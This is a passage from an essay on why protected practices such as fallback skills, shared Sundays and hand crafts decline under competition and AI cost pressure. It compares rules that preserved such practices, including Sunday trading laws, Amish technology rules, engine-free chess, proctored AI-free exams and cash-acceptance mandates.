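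Milder competition also corrects fewer mistakes. A community that doesn't mind losing members can ignore the warning without being forced to change. For such cases, Christiano considers temporarily restricting what people may do until they show enough competence. Somebody would have to decide what counts as competence, and Mill would have strongly opposed this. A narrower rule against binding commitments looks easier to defend. Christiano thinks the avoidable losses come mainly from people locking in a bad view, and he would most like to restrict commitments that AI might make possible, such as an instruction to enforce a community's present beliefs forever. A community that cannot bind its descendants can be wrong for a generation and still recover. But if Mill was right about how quickly people lose the ability to imagine alternatives, those descendants will also need neighbours who live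 differently.

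## Why do protected spaces tend to disappear?

A community that lives differently can disappear even if nobody wants it to. Its population may grow a little more slowly than its rivals', or its costs may rise every year while its budget stays the same. Economists have described several such causes. Each works only under certain conditions, so anyone who wants to save a practice has to know which cause threatens it.

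### Slower growth

Suppose half of a country's furniture comes from workshops that train apprentices in hand tools, and half comes from workshops that don't. Training uses money that rivals spend on expansion, so the output of the training workshops grows 2% a year more slowly. Their share of the market after *t* years is

1 / (1 + 1.02^t)

That share falls from 50% to about 27% in 50 years and 12% in 100. This can happen without anyone going bankrupt. Even at its fastest, the decline is only half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss.

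A practice can grow even as its market share shrinks. If the training workshops grow by 1% a year and their rivals by 3%, the workshops' share still falls to 12% by the end of the century, but they make 2.7 times as much furniture as at the start. If the total market stays the same size, the same fall in share cuts their output by about three-quarters.

Selection is especially likely to eliminate a fallback, because a fallback helps only rarely but uses resources every year. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon. Animals with shields use 1% more energy. Between flares, the unshielded animals drive the shielded ones almost to extinction, so when the next flare comes, only a few recent mutants with shields survive to repopulate the planet. If there are too few, the species dies out.

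Crises can save a practice if they come often enough. In the furniture trade, a shortage of machine parts that closed half the rivals and spared the training workshops would make up for 35 years of the workshops' slower growth. If such a shortage happened every 35 years, the workshops' market share would swing between 33% and 50% indefinitely. If it happened once a century, they would enter the first crisis with 12% of the market and the second with less than 4%.

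A practice can also survive by gaining converts, and a small one doesn't need many. At a 12% share, the training workshops would keep that share if about 1 in 400 of their rivals took up training each year. The mechanism doesn't apply where growth doesn't depend on efficiency. An amateur choir recruits people who like to sing, so a cheaper way of producing music doesn't directly reduce its membership.

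### Rising relative cost

A practice can become more expensive even when the people who do it are as good as ever. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained how in *Performing Arts* (1966). Output per hour in the American economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century, and wages had risen with it. But musicians at a concert can't save labour the way a car factory can, because their labour is what the audience comes for.

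Suppose a concert and a table each take 100 hours of work. At a wage of 20 an hour, each costs 2,000. If wages grow 2% a year, they double in 35 years. By then, carpenters with better machines make the table in 50 hours, so it still costs 2,000. The concert still takes 100 hours, so it now costs 4,000. The orchestra has to pay the higher wage, or young musicians will eventually choose other careers.

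The economist William Nordhaus tested this account on American industry data from 1948 to 2001 and found that it held. People can still afford concerts, however. In Policy Options, Baumol describes a note from the economist Joan Robinson, who pointed out that the real cost of anything is the human labour it takes. In the example, a concert costs 100 hours' wages both before and after the 35 years, so people can buy as many concerts as before and more tables as well. Baumol concluded that a society with rising productivity can always afford such services, and that the danger is governments believing otherwise. A year at an American college cost about 3,500 dollars in 1980 and nearly 20,500 in 2008, yet a growing share of the population went.

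Baumol applied the argument to the alarming projection that American health care will take 62% of the average income in 2105, up from 15% in 2005, if its costs keep rising at their recent rate. If incomes grow by 2% a year, measured by how much they buy of everything else, people in 2105 will still have about three times as much left after health care as people had in 2005. If incomes grow by less than about 0.8% a year, they will have less left. The projection also involves more than the cost disease, because a service whose price rises only in line with wages takes a constant share of income, as the concert does.

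A society that can afford a practice may still let it disappear. The Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold* quotes Baumol's warning that the economy could drift towards plentiful goods and scarce services, with the poor going short first. This can happen through budgets. If a city raises its orchestra's grant in line with the price of tables, the grant pays for half as many hours of music after 35 years, although the council has never voted for a cut.

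Rising cost does the most damage where buyers will accept a cheaper substitute. Students and parents mostly saw no substitute for college, but many listeners are happy with a recording. The economist Peter Albin, reviewing *Performing Arts*, thought the book's comparison with the whole economy understated the problem, because live music competes with recording and broadcasting, where the audience for an hour's playing had grown enormously. These industries also bid up the pay of the other staff that concert halls need. ArtsJournal makes a similar point about audiences today, who can afford live performance but may not want to spend their money on it.

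The same mechanism can affect a single person. The LessWrong writer alkjash imagines Deborah, a crime novelist whose children's detective becomes a hit. Each month she plans to start the historical romance she has been dreaming about, but she writes another detective story instead to pay the mortgage on her new house, a pressure she could have avoided by keeping her old one. An afternoon spent on the romance now costs her far more in lost income than it did before she was famous. People who do well in a protected space may therefore be the first to feel that they can't afford to stay in it.

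AI also raises the relative cost of human work, by making the substitute cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost of human work doubles in just over three months relative to software whose price falls this fast, while the cost of a concert takes 35 years to double relative to the cost of tables.

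A practice can therefore go from safe to far more expensive than the alternative before anyone has organised a defence. Suppose a translator charges 100 for a document that software could translate equally well for 1,300. A year later the software also costs 100, and the year after that, less than 8. Further price cuts then make little difference, since the client already saves more than 92 of the original 100. How soon the software matches their price matters more to the translators, who may have only a year or two to notice and find somebody willing to pay for protection.

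Market prices for finished work may fall more slowly than this. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real costs. The decline they measure also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to about 5-fold two years later. A reader of their article added that real work involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result.

Those human checks become the next target for cost-cutting. If software drafts a contract for 10 and a lawyer checks it for 20, the lawyer accounts for two-thirds of the cost. If the price of the draft falls 13-fold, the lawyer accounts for 96% of the cost, and a manager who still wants savings can find them only in the lawyer's check.

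### Value that nobody collects

Some services close even though they are worth more than they cost. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, pointed to hospitals, national parks and city transport, which many people use rarely and unpredictably. Restarting such a service after it closes can be expensive or impossible. People who don't use it may therefore be willing to pay to keep it available, but the service has no way to charge them.

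Suppose a ferry that runs beside a new bridge costs 50,000 a year. Its 1,000 regular passengers each pay 40 a year and would not pay more. Another 9,000 residents never board it, but each would pay 2 a year to keep it running in case the bridge closes.

| | People | Value to each | Total value | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Other residents | 9,000 | 2 | 18,000 | 0 |
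| All | 10,000 | – | 58,000 | 40,000 |

The ferry is worth 58,000 and costs 50,000, but its owner loses 10,000 a year and shuts it down. Asking for donations probably wouldn't help, because each resident can reason that a donation of 2 won't decide whether the ferry survives, and that they can use it if it does, whether or not they gave. A compulsory charge of 1.12 per resident would cover the loss and leave them all better off. Similarly, in Battu's adoption externality, colleagues gain from a skill that someone else keeps up, but don't pay that person for it.

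Customers who leave make things worse for those who stay. With 1,250 passengers paying 40 each, the ferry would break even. If 250 of them switch to the bridge, the other 1,000 would have to pay 50 each to keep the ferry going, which is more than it is worth to them. The 250 save some time and have no reason to consider the loss to the others.

Uncollected value doesn't justify saving everything. If the other residents would pay only 1 each, the ferry would be worth 49,000 and ought to close. But nobody knows the true figure. In a survey, residents who never expect to pay can name any sum, and those who expect a bill have a reason to name a low one. Supporters of any service facing closure can therefore claim that it has a large option value, and they are hard to prove wrong.

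The argument also fails if someone could hire another ferry within a week, because residents would then lose little by letting this one go. Sometimes the owner can also charge people directly for keeping the service available. Motorists pay every year for breakdown cover they may never use, because the company can refuse to rescue those who haven't paid. This is harder for a hospital, which can't decently turn away someone who is bleeding.

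Deciding early may also help. *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences* considers goods that people can usefully decide on before they know who will need them. Residents who might live on either side of the river in ten years have more reason to agree on a ferry than those who have already bought their houses.

### Practices that need company

Some activities lose their worth as other people give them up, and the sociologists Young and Lim (2014) argue in *Time as a Network Good* that free time is one of them. Using surveys of more than half a million Americans, they found that people feel better at weekends and worse when the working week begins, even if they are unemployed. Unemployed people get about 75% of the weekend boost that workers get, according to ScienceBlog's *Weekend happiness, unemployment blues*. At weekends, workers' time with their families rises from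 three and a half hours a day to almost seven, and people who spend the weekend alone get little benefit from it.

Escape from work probably matters too. *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, which also uses Gallup's daily poll, found that weekends improve full-time workers' emotions twice as much as everybody else's. This suggests that company is only part of what makes a weekend pleasant. It doesn't contradict Young and Lim, because the comparison group includes pensioners and part-time workers as well as the unemployed. The study also found that people rate their lives as a whole no higher at weekends.

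French public holidays provide stronger evidence, because they show people giving up income to spend time together. All Saints' Day falls on a Friday one year and a Sunday another, so the number of weekdays employees have off changes for reasons unrelated to how much anyone wants to work. Self-employed people get no paid holidays, but *The Value of Leisure Synchronization* (Georges-Kot, Goux and Maurin, 2022) found that when an employee gets an extra day off, about 30–40% of self-employed partners take the same day off without pay.

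They didn't make up for it by working more at other times, and the effect vanished once the partner had retired and was at home anyway. The comparison group was self-employed people whose partners were also self-employed, so slow business on those days is an unlikely explanation. A large minority therefore valued a day together more than a day's income. The same economists had already found, in *Following the Crowd* (2017), that extra leisure for French parents led workers in other households to want more too.

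A small example shows how a shared day off can collapse. Everyone in a town has ten friends. A free Sunday is worth 20 to each person, plus 10 for each friend who is also free, so it is worth 120 when nobody works. Shops offer 100 for working on Sunday, and everyone turns them down.

Now one shop offers 130 to one person, who takes the job and gains 10. Each of the ten friends loses 10, so the town is 90 worse off. The friends still prefer a free Sunday, now worth 110 to them, to an ordinary job at 100. But anyone with three friends at work has a free Sunday worth only 90 and will take the ordinary job. Their own friends then have less reason to stay at home. If this spreads to everyone, they all earn 100 on a day that used to be worth 120 to them, and nobody can bring back the old Sunday alone, because a free Sunday without friends is worth only 20.

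This kind of practice can look very stable until shortly before it fails. While nearly everyone takes part, each person has a strong reason to stay, and small temptations have no effect. But the practice can fail if enough people leave at about the same time. Recovery is then difficult because each person has little reason to return while most others stay away, although a law that closed all the shops at once would bring the free Sunday back in a week.

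Crafts can depend on other people in the same way. Violin makers need people who season the right wood, teach beginners and can tell a good violin from a bad one. If half the makers in a region retire, the rest may lose their timber merchant even if they have plenty of orders themselves. The simulation by Derex and colleagues suggests that small groups are also more likely to forget complex techniques.

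The mechanism does not apply to things that people enjoy equally well alone. Someone who fishes for the quiet may even gain when others stop coming. The mechanism is also weaker in groups small enough to discuss the problem. Six friends can agree to keep Sunday free, and each will know who broke the agreement.

### Why nobody can compete less alone

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander thinks slack in general has the same problem as the free Sunday: no individual can safely choose to compete less, even if the whole group would do better with less competition. For example, because frequent reviews work against long projects, a researcher who starts one while others don't may lose out to a colleague who publishes fashionable papers.

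The essay's solution is nested competition, in which the competitors belong to groups that also compete with each other. A cell could multiply faster by turning cancerous, but this would kill the body, so evolution has favoured bodies with rules against such growth and immune systems that destroy cancerous cells. Foxes have no such rules, so those that breed fastest leave the most descendants, until there are too few rabbits and most of the foxes starve.

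A university can shield its researchers from competitive pressure, as a body does for its cells. It wants to be famous for its research over decades, and it can set binding rules for its staff, such as tenure. If tenure produces better work than annual review, universities that offer it should do better than those that don't, and others should copy them. Alexander doubts that real universities have found the best rules this way, because politics and resistance to change interfere.

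The essay also describes how Eddie Lampert removed such a shield at Sears, the American retailer he ran. A company's departments normally don't have to win each other's business, but Lampert made them trade as if they were separate firms. The product department, for example, had to pay the marketing department for advertising. This worked very badly and contributed to the company's collapse. Sears had other troubles, but the case suggests that ordinary companies survive partly because they limit internal competition.

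Nested competition works only if the outer group can punish members who break its rules, and even then members may comply in unwelcome ways. Scientists once tried to breed insects that would limit their own numbers. They killed off any group that grew too large, but the insects evolved to eat each other's young, which kept the groups small without any insect having fewer offspring. A ministry that rewards universities for tolerating failure should likewise expect some of them to relabel ordinary projects as risky ones.

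A more serious limit is that competition between groups protects only the slack that helps a group win. A university has a reason to shelter research that will make it famous. It has much less reason to maintain a fallback that would mainly benefit the rest of the country, and none to keep a choir that attracts no students. So even a perfect system of competing groups would preserve some discoveries and skills but neglect much of what people value for its own sake.

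The outer group may also be under pressure. If one hospital gives up its AI-free mornings to see more patients, its neighbours may have to follow. A national rule can stop this, but if patients can easily travel abroad for cheaper treatment, the whole country faces the same choice each hospital did. There are also fewer groups to learn from at each higher level. Good company rules can spread because there are millions of firms and bad ones fail, but there are only about two hundred countries, they seldom fail, and their citizens suffer when they do. The world as a whole has no rivals, so any common rule has to come from agreement.

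### When buyers want a person

A practice can survive all this without protection if enough buyers will pay extra because a person did the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects this demand to grow. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people become richer in real terms, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on services such as restaurants, teaching and entertainment. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. On this view, Baumol's rising costs are good for workers, because spending and jobs move to the services that resist automation.

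Imas's favourite example is Starbucks, which could have automated most of its coffee-making years ago. It tried running its cafes with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that comfortable seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded customers to stay. This is the company's account of its own strategy, but Starbucks had a financial reason to keep the machines if customers didn't mind them.

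People say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than for work by AI. People can say this without having to pay, so Abel and Johnson (2025) used real incentives in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, an experiment on short stories with 654 people. Their article about the experiment is subtitled "Human authorship may matter less to you than you think".

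The largest recent test with real money found no premium. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game between rounds. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions in one attempt, without any testing. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, under a rule that made it in their interest to answer truthfully.

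In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. Games by professionals, such as graphic designers and game developers, also sold for less than the AI's. But before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

Buyers who didn't know who had designed each game paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones, and buyers who knew paid 6.0 cents more. The difference between these figures could easily be due to chance. The first group hadn't guessed which games were the AI's, since they thought both kinds were about equally likely to be human-designed. The experiment could have missed a small preference for human work, but a preference large enough to keep an expensive practice alive would probably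 have shown up.

The result may not apply to everything people buy. Every game involved an AI coding agent, so buyers couldn't choose one made entirely by hand. They also played for only about a minute and never met the designer. Imas expects people to care more about who made a thing when they want something others can't have, and reports an experiment with art prints that fits this. When people learned that a print was the only copy, the value they put on it rose by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. Those percentages measure the appeal of owning the only copy, not how much more people would pay for human art in general. They still suggest that demand for human work will be strongest for rare or personal things and weak for cheap, anonymous ones.

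Even if a few buyers strongly prefer human work, their demand may not be enough to sustain it. If one customer in twenty will pay three times the price for a hand-bound book, a city may support several binders and a village none, because a binder has fixed costs, like the ferry. Customers also need an income. Imas accepts that labour's share of the economy may shrink, and thinks the argument works best for rich countries. If most of the gains from AI went to a small group of owners, demand for human work would depend largely on what those owners liked.

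Some people will keep a practice going because they enjoy it, whatever buyers think. In Conlon and Schwardmann's first study, 87.5% of the designers enjoyed making their game at least moderately, and 71.5% would pay for a link that let them keep or share it. Enjoyment keeps choirs going, and it may save many crafts as hobbies. It is less likely to save work that is dull, dangerous or difficult to learn in the evenings, such as running a reactor by hand.

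Markets for human work also preserve only what customers notice and value. Starbucks brought back baristas who write on cups, but writing on cups doesn't require knowing how to make coffee without the machine. A patient may pay for a doctor who listens and not care whether the doctor or the software made the diagnosis. Hospitals would then keep doctors to talk with patients and let the doctors' diagnostic skills lapse.

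## Which rules have made protected spaces last?

Rules can sometimes preserve a practice that customers won't pay enough to sustain. The best-known study of such rules is *Governing the Commons* (1990), in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had looked after shared fishing grounds, pastures or irrigation canals for generations with others that had failed to. The lasting ones tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring by people who answered to the users, penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences, and a say for members in changing the rules. Ostrom's full list of eight design principles also includes contributions in proportion to benefits, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that lets users organise themselves and, in large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones.

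Protected spaces face a similar problem, because a member can often gain by breaking a rule that benefits everyone. Here are five examples:

| | The rule | Who pays | Who notices a breach | How people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of rest | Shops stay shut on Sunday | Shops, their staff and customers | Anyone walking past | Campaign for repeal, or shop across the border |
| Amish districts | Members do without certain technologies | Members, in time and income | Neighbours | Decline baptism, or leave later at a higher price |
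| Chess and Go | No computer help during a game | Organisers, and players who submit to searches | Officials and statisticians | Stop competing, or play where engines are legal |
| AI-free exams | No AI in the exam room | Teachers, and students who depend on the tools | Supervisors or classmates | Choose other courses, or graduate |
| Cash | Shops must take notes and coins | Shops and banks, then their customers | Customers whose money a shop won't take | Pay by card |

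### Closed on Sundays

A free Sunday loses value as more of a person's friends take Sunday jobs. A closing law prevents this by keeping the first shop from opening. By the end of the nineteenth century, nearly every American state banned some activities on Sunday. These "blue laws" were easy to enforce because an open shop is hard to hide. Columbia, South Carolina, was still arresting people for defying the state's law in December 1984, and the state repealed it in 1985.

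Exceptions did much to weaken Sunday laws. In Arkansas, a shop could sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not cameras. Some New Jersey counties allowed the sale of disposable nappies but not washable ones. The Supreme Court upheld Sunday laws in 1961, but said that a law could be struck down if its distinctions were unrelated to its purpose. Opponents then used the odd exceptions to win cases. In other states, including New York and Illinois, exceptions piled up until it was unclear whether the law still constrained anyone.

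Gruber and Hungerman (2006), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, used the repeals to measure how much these laws had protected churchgoing. They compared ten states that repealed their laws between 1975 and 1991 with six that had done so by 1973. They used a national survey in which 11,720 Catholics and Protestants reported how often they went to church, on a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week).

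Repeal lowered attendance by 0.21 points, about 5% of the average. The share of people who went every week fell by 15%, but the share who never went did not change, so regular churchgoers seem to have gone less often without stopping altogether. Membership of church groups also fell, while membership of other groups, such as sports and political clubs, held steady. A general retreat from social life is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

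Churchgoing might already have been declining in the states that chose to repeal. Gruber and Hungerman looked for a fall in the two years before repeal and found none, though the margin of error was wide enough that they could have missed a decline as large as the effect itself. But the estimated effect grew to 0.35 points when they allowed each state its own trend over time.

Spending per member in four large denominations also dropped by 6.3% after repeal. Households reported giving 109 dollars less a year to religious organisations, about a quarter of the average, but that estimate rests on only three repeals and was not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests.

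Gruber and Hungerman also followed people who were aged 14 to 21 in 1979. After repeal, heavy drinking rose by 5.5 percentage points more among those who had attended church that year than among non-attenders in the same state. This closed about half the gap between the two groups. Among all the young people, the rise was only 1.5 points and could have been chance.

Most churchgoing therefore survived without the law. Churches had their own buildings, staff and reasons for people to come, and the law had mainly affected how often regulars attended. The study did not measure changes in family meals or visits to friends, which no organisation supports and which might have suffered more.

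A protected space can survive exceptions to its rules if lawmakers fix the loopholes. When Poland restricted Sunday trading in 2018, it exempted post offices. Convenience stores began handling parcels and opened as post offices, until parliament narrowed the exemption in 2022. Germany's constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest, which makes exceptions harder to create. In 2009, the Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin law that had let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas.

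### Rules that members can change

The Amish are a Christian group in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy. In 2015 they had nearly 2,200 church districts of roughly sixteen to twenty households each. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes how members review their district's rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for them, but manages the agenda and can slow a change by delaying the vote.

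Few technologies are off limits to everyone. The districts mostly want to stop people becoming so self-reliant that they no longer need each other, so many rules distinguish between owning a thing and using it. A man may hire a driver but not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. The rules are strictest in schools, less strict in homes and loosest on distant building sites, where members have to compete with outsiders for work.

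The rules inconvenience the members themselves. A deli owner told Michigan Public (2013) that he would love to have accounting software, because he does all his books with pencil and paper. Nolt found shops that advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner stands beside an outdoor telephone.

The districts have also reversed changes that went badly. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively disconnected them in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Because telephones were useful, families later put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes.

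Mobile phones have been harder to deal with. Building contractors started using them in the early 1990s because new housing sites had no landlines, and during the recession around 2009, more business owners argued that they couldn't compete without them. Phones then gained internet access, and nobody could tell what a neighbour was looking at on one. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned a group of young people that internet access had made private the decisions the community used to make together.

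Some Amish districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania settled on a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to the mobile network. Members who had mobile phones gave them up. The box can't send texts or open a website, and it is difficult to hide. But The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement arguing over a similar device that plugs into a car's cigarette lighter and so works more or less as a mobile phone.

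When someone tests a rule, an Amish district may tolerate it for months or years before asking them to stop. According to Elizabethtown College, members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and those who break the promise face church discipline and possibly excommunication. Because baptism comes in the late teens or later, people can leave before making that promise. By most estimates, more than four in five stay, but that figure is hard to interpret because people who leave can lose much of their contact with their families, and children don't choose how they are raised.

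### Chess with and without engines

Chess and Go tournaments forbid computer help during a game but not before it. Players train with programs far stronger than any human, then play without them. Organisers have to guard a room for a few hours, which is much easier than checking what thousands of players do at home.

Even so, enforcement is elaborate. The international chess federation, FIDE, bans phones, smart glasses and watches from the playing hall, and players must agree to searches. The Bridge reports that officials at the 2025 World Cup used detectors that find electronic components even in devices that are switched off. They also ran every game through software to identify players performing far above their rating.

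FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set thresholds for statistical evidence of cheating. The test measures how much better a player's moves are than their rating predicts, in standard deviations. At 5.00 in a face-to-face event, FIDE presumes cheating and the player has to prove otherwise. An honest player would reach that score about once in 3.5 million tries. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence but isn't enough alone, because an honest player would reach it about once in 160 tries, and a tournament with 200 honest players would probably have at least one who did.

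Penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence. The Hoogeveen Chess *Fair Play Policy* (2024) starts with a warning and a ten-minute penalty on the clock, and ends with disqualification and a report to FIDE. For lesser breaches, FIDE can ban a player for one, two or three months. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* reports a much heavier penalty after an allegation of phone use at the Spanish team championship. FIDE suspended one year of that ban on condition of good behaviour. In Go, the Chinese Weiqi Association banned a professional for eight years for using AI in the 2024 national championship.

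FIDE also acts against reckless accusers. A complaint based only on someone playing better than their rating counts as unfounded, and severe or repeated unfounded complaints can go to the ethics commission. This matters because surveillance also has drawbacks. In ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, Pein complains that anti-cheating measures have become excessive when there has been hardly any cheating at FIDE events. The small number of cases could mean either that the measures work or that they weren't needed.

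Correspondence chess has no such rule. Opponents exchange moves over months and may use any program they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that hard-working humans could still add something until recently. In one game, a published guide and the engines of the day favoured castling on the 21st move. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

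Then neural-network engines arrived, and within about two years winning became extremely hard. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), 75.0% of games in the 25th final were draws, compared with 93.4% in the 30th and 87.5% in the 32nd. The last figure would have been about 97% without one competitor, who lost 13 of 16 games.

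Correspondence chess survives, and its federation is trying to make it competitive again. The federation's 2026 rules include a world title in Chess 960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes databases of openings less useful. A ban on engines works in a tournament hall, but it would be almost impossible to enforce among people playing at home.

### Examinations without AI

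Universities are now trying to enforce a similar boundary, and one of the oldest systems for this has just failed. From 1893, Princeton University held exams with no teacher in the room. Students signed a pledge that they had not cheated and were required to report anyone who did. A student-run committee judged the cases.

In the memo *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, two of the university's deans explain what went wrong (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026). They report that AI had made cheating easier and small devices had made it harder for classmates to see. Students had also become afraid that others would shame them on social media if they reported cheating openly. Many reports were anonymous, which left the committee little to follow up. Teachers had meanwhile replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, so more depended on unproctored exams.

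Student surveys support the same conclusion. In The Daily Princetonian's survey of the class of 2026, 24.8% of respondents said they had cheated on an assignment or exam. The paper's survey of the previous class found an apparent rise in violations but no significant increase in students called before the committee. These surveys cover all kinds of work and include only the students who answered, so they can't show how common cheating was in the exam room.

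On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted, with one vote against, to put supervisors in every exam from July. Bonette (2026) reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that 50.1% of 806 students surveyed favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it. The supervisors only act as witnesses, and the student committee still decides cases. Some former students wrote in to mourn the change, and one remembered a little surge of pride each time he signed the pledge. For these people, the old system also protected trust, which supervision can't restore.

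Other universities have been more cautious. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* announced that supervising exams will be optional for teachers from September 2026. It recommends that departments treat all sections of a course alike, which would also stop students from choosing a section because its exams are unsupervised. At Middlebury College, the economics department began supervising its exams in 2014, but AACRAO, an association of university registrars, reports that a proposal to supervise exams across the whole college failed in December 2025.

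England's university regulator, the Office for Students, has urged universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Universities whose assessments fall short could face sanctions.

Such rules would burden some students more than others. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students use AI tools to learn. Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) reports that people writing in a second language do worse in timed, handwritten tests. Critics quoted there also point out that more than half of American students take at least one course online, where exam-room rules have no effect.

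AI-free exams are too new to count as a lasting success, and their safeguards may soon need strengthening again. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who calls a case in New Zealand the tip of the iceberg. Chess organisers can search a few hundred players, but a university would have to search thousands of students several times a year.

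### Cash and the problem of too few users

Requiring shops to accept cash preserves a way to pay when electronic payment fails. During the blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many card terminals stopped working, but people with banknotes could still buy food from shops that stayed open.

Denmark requires most staffed shops to accept cash, with an exception at night to reduce robberies. Norwegian law long gave customers a right to pay in cash, but many shops refused cash and faced no real penalty. In October 2024, Norway replaced that law with a clearer rule that covers purchases up to 20,000 kroner and allows fines. In Sweden, a shop can generally refuse cash by putting up a sign. The share of Swedes who paid for their latest shop purchase in cash fell from roughly 40% in 2010 to about 10% in 2020. Cash use has fallen steeply in Norway too, so most of the Swedish decline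 would probably have happened even under a stricter law.

Cash is a protected space that anyone can leave by paying with a card, without breaking a rule. As fewer people use cash, each cash payment has to cover more of the cost of tills, guards and vans, the same problem the ferry had. Requiring shops to accept cash does not keep nearby cash machines open, so Sweden requires its largest banks to provide cash withdrawals, and Britain passed a law in 2023 to protect access to cash. The British law still lets shops refuse it. Cash works in an emergency only if people can get it and shops will take it, so protecting only access or only acceptance may achieve very little.

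### Where Ostrom's checklist fits

Ostrom's principles fit the Amish best. A district is small, its members make the rules, neighbours monitor one another, and penalties start gently. Chess also fits most of the principles, but ordinary players have little direct say over the rules. Princeton gave students a large role in running the honour system, but that didn't save it. In these cases, giving members a say helped people adjust a rule but was neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule to last.

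Monitoring separates the successes from the failures more clearly. Princeton's honor system is the closest to a test of this, because the pledge, the committee and the duty to report all stayed the same while classmates became less able to see cheating and less willing to report it. Complaints about the system, which had lasted 133 years, surged within a few years. The difficulty of detecting violations also makes it impossible to ban engines from correspondence chess, and explains why some Amish districts prefer a phone that is too big to hide.

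But Sunday laws failed even though everyone could see who was breaking them. For a rule to last, someone also has to lose from a breach and be able to do something about it. A chess player whose opponent cheats loses the game and can complain at once. When a shop opened on a Sunday, its rivals lost sales, but they could demand the right to open too. Retailers and trade unions were each divided over the laws. Gruber and Hungerman cite a study that looked for social and political conditions consistently associated with having a Sunday law, such as strong unions or fewer women in paid work, and found none, so nobody can say with much confidence why some states kept their laws longer.

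Ostrom's list fits worst where a space suffers from too little use. Herders ruin a pasture by grazing too many animals on it, so monitors and fines can protect it. Cash declines because people stop using it, and no sensible penalty would make them start again. This kind of space needs a subsidy or a duty on whoever provides the service.

The checklist also assumes that the people who keep the rule get most of the benefit. Farmers who share a canal watch each other because a neighbour who takes too much leaves them short. But a doctor who quietly switches the software on during the hospital's unaided mornings takes nothing from colleagues, and the patients who would have needed a skilled doctor in an outage will never know. A hospital therefore can't count on colleagues to report each other. It would do better to check the software's log, which would record when somebody had used it.

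The rules that lasted also had a purpose that helped people judge new cases. Amish districts could ask whether a device would make people need each other less, and chess officials can ask whether a player got help during the game. A law that allows one kind of nappy and bans another gives no such guidance, so people can use each exception to argue for another.

### The rules nobody remembers

This evidence comes from a few well-known cases, and spaces that survive are easier to find than those that don't. Suppose 90% of all protected spaces had clear boundaries, and boundaries made no difference to survival. About 90% of the survivors would still have clear boundaries, and anyone who studied only the survivors might conclude that boundaries had helped them last. The same mistake is possible with universities that have kept tenure, or with industries that grew behind tariffs. Ostrom guarded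 against it by including failures, but people record only some failures, and those may not be typical.

The Amish are a good example because the families who stayed in Europe can be compared with those who emigrated to America. The group began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Those who stayed shared the same faith and many of the same rules, but they gradually merged with their neighbours, and the last Amish congregation in Europe joined the Mennonites in 1937. One common explanation is that they were too scattered to live as a community. If that is right, the American districts owe some of their success to cheap land, not only to their rules.

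A fairer test would list every space of one kind at some date and follow them all to see which lasted. American Sunday laws almost allow this, since nearly every state once had one. Most states repealed their general bans on Sunday trading in the decades after 1961. By the time Gruber and Hungerman published their results, only a few remained, according to MIT News' *The cost of repealing blue laws*.

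## What does protection cost, and what is worth protecting?

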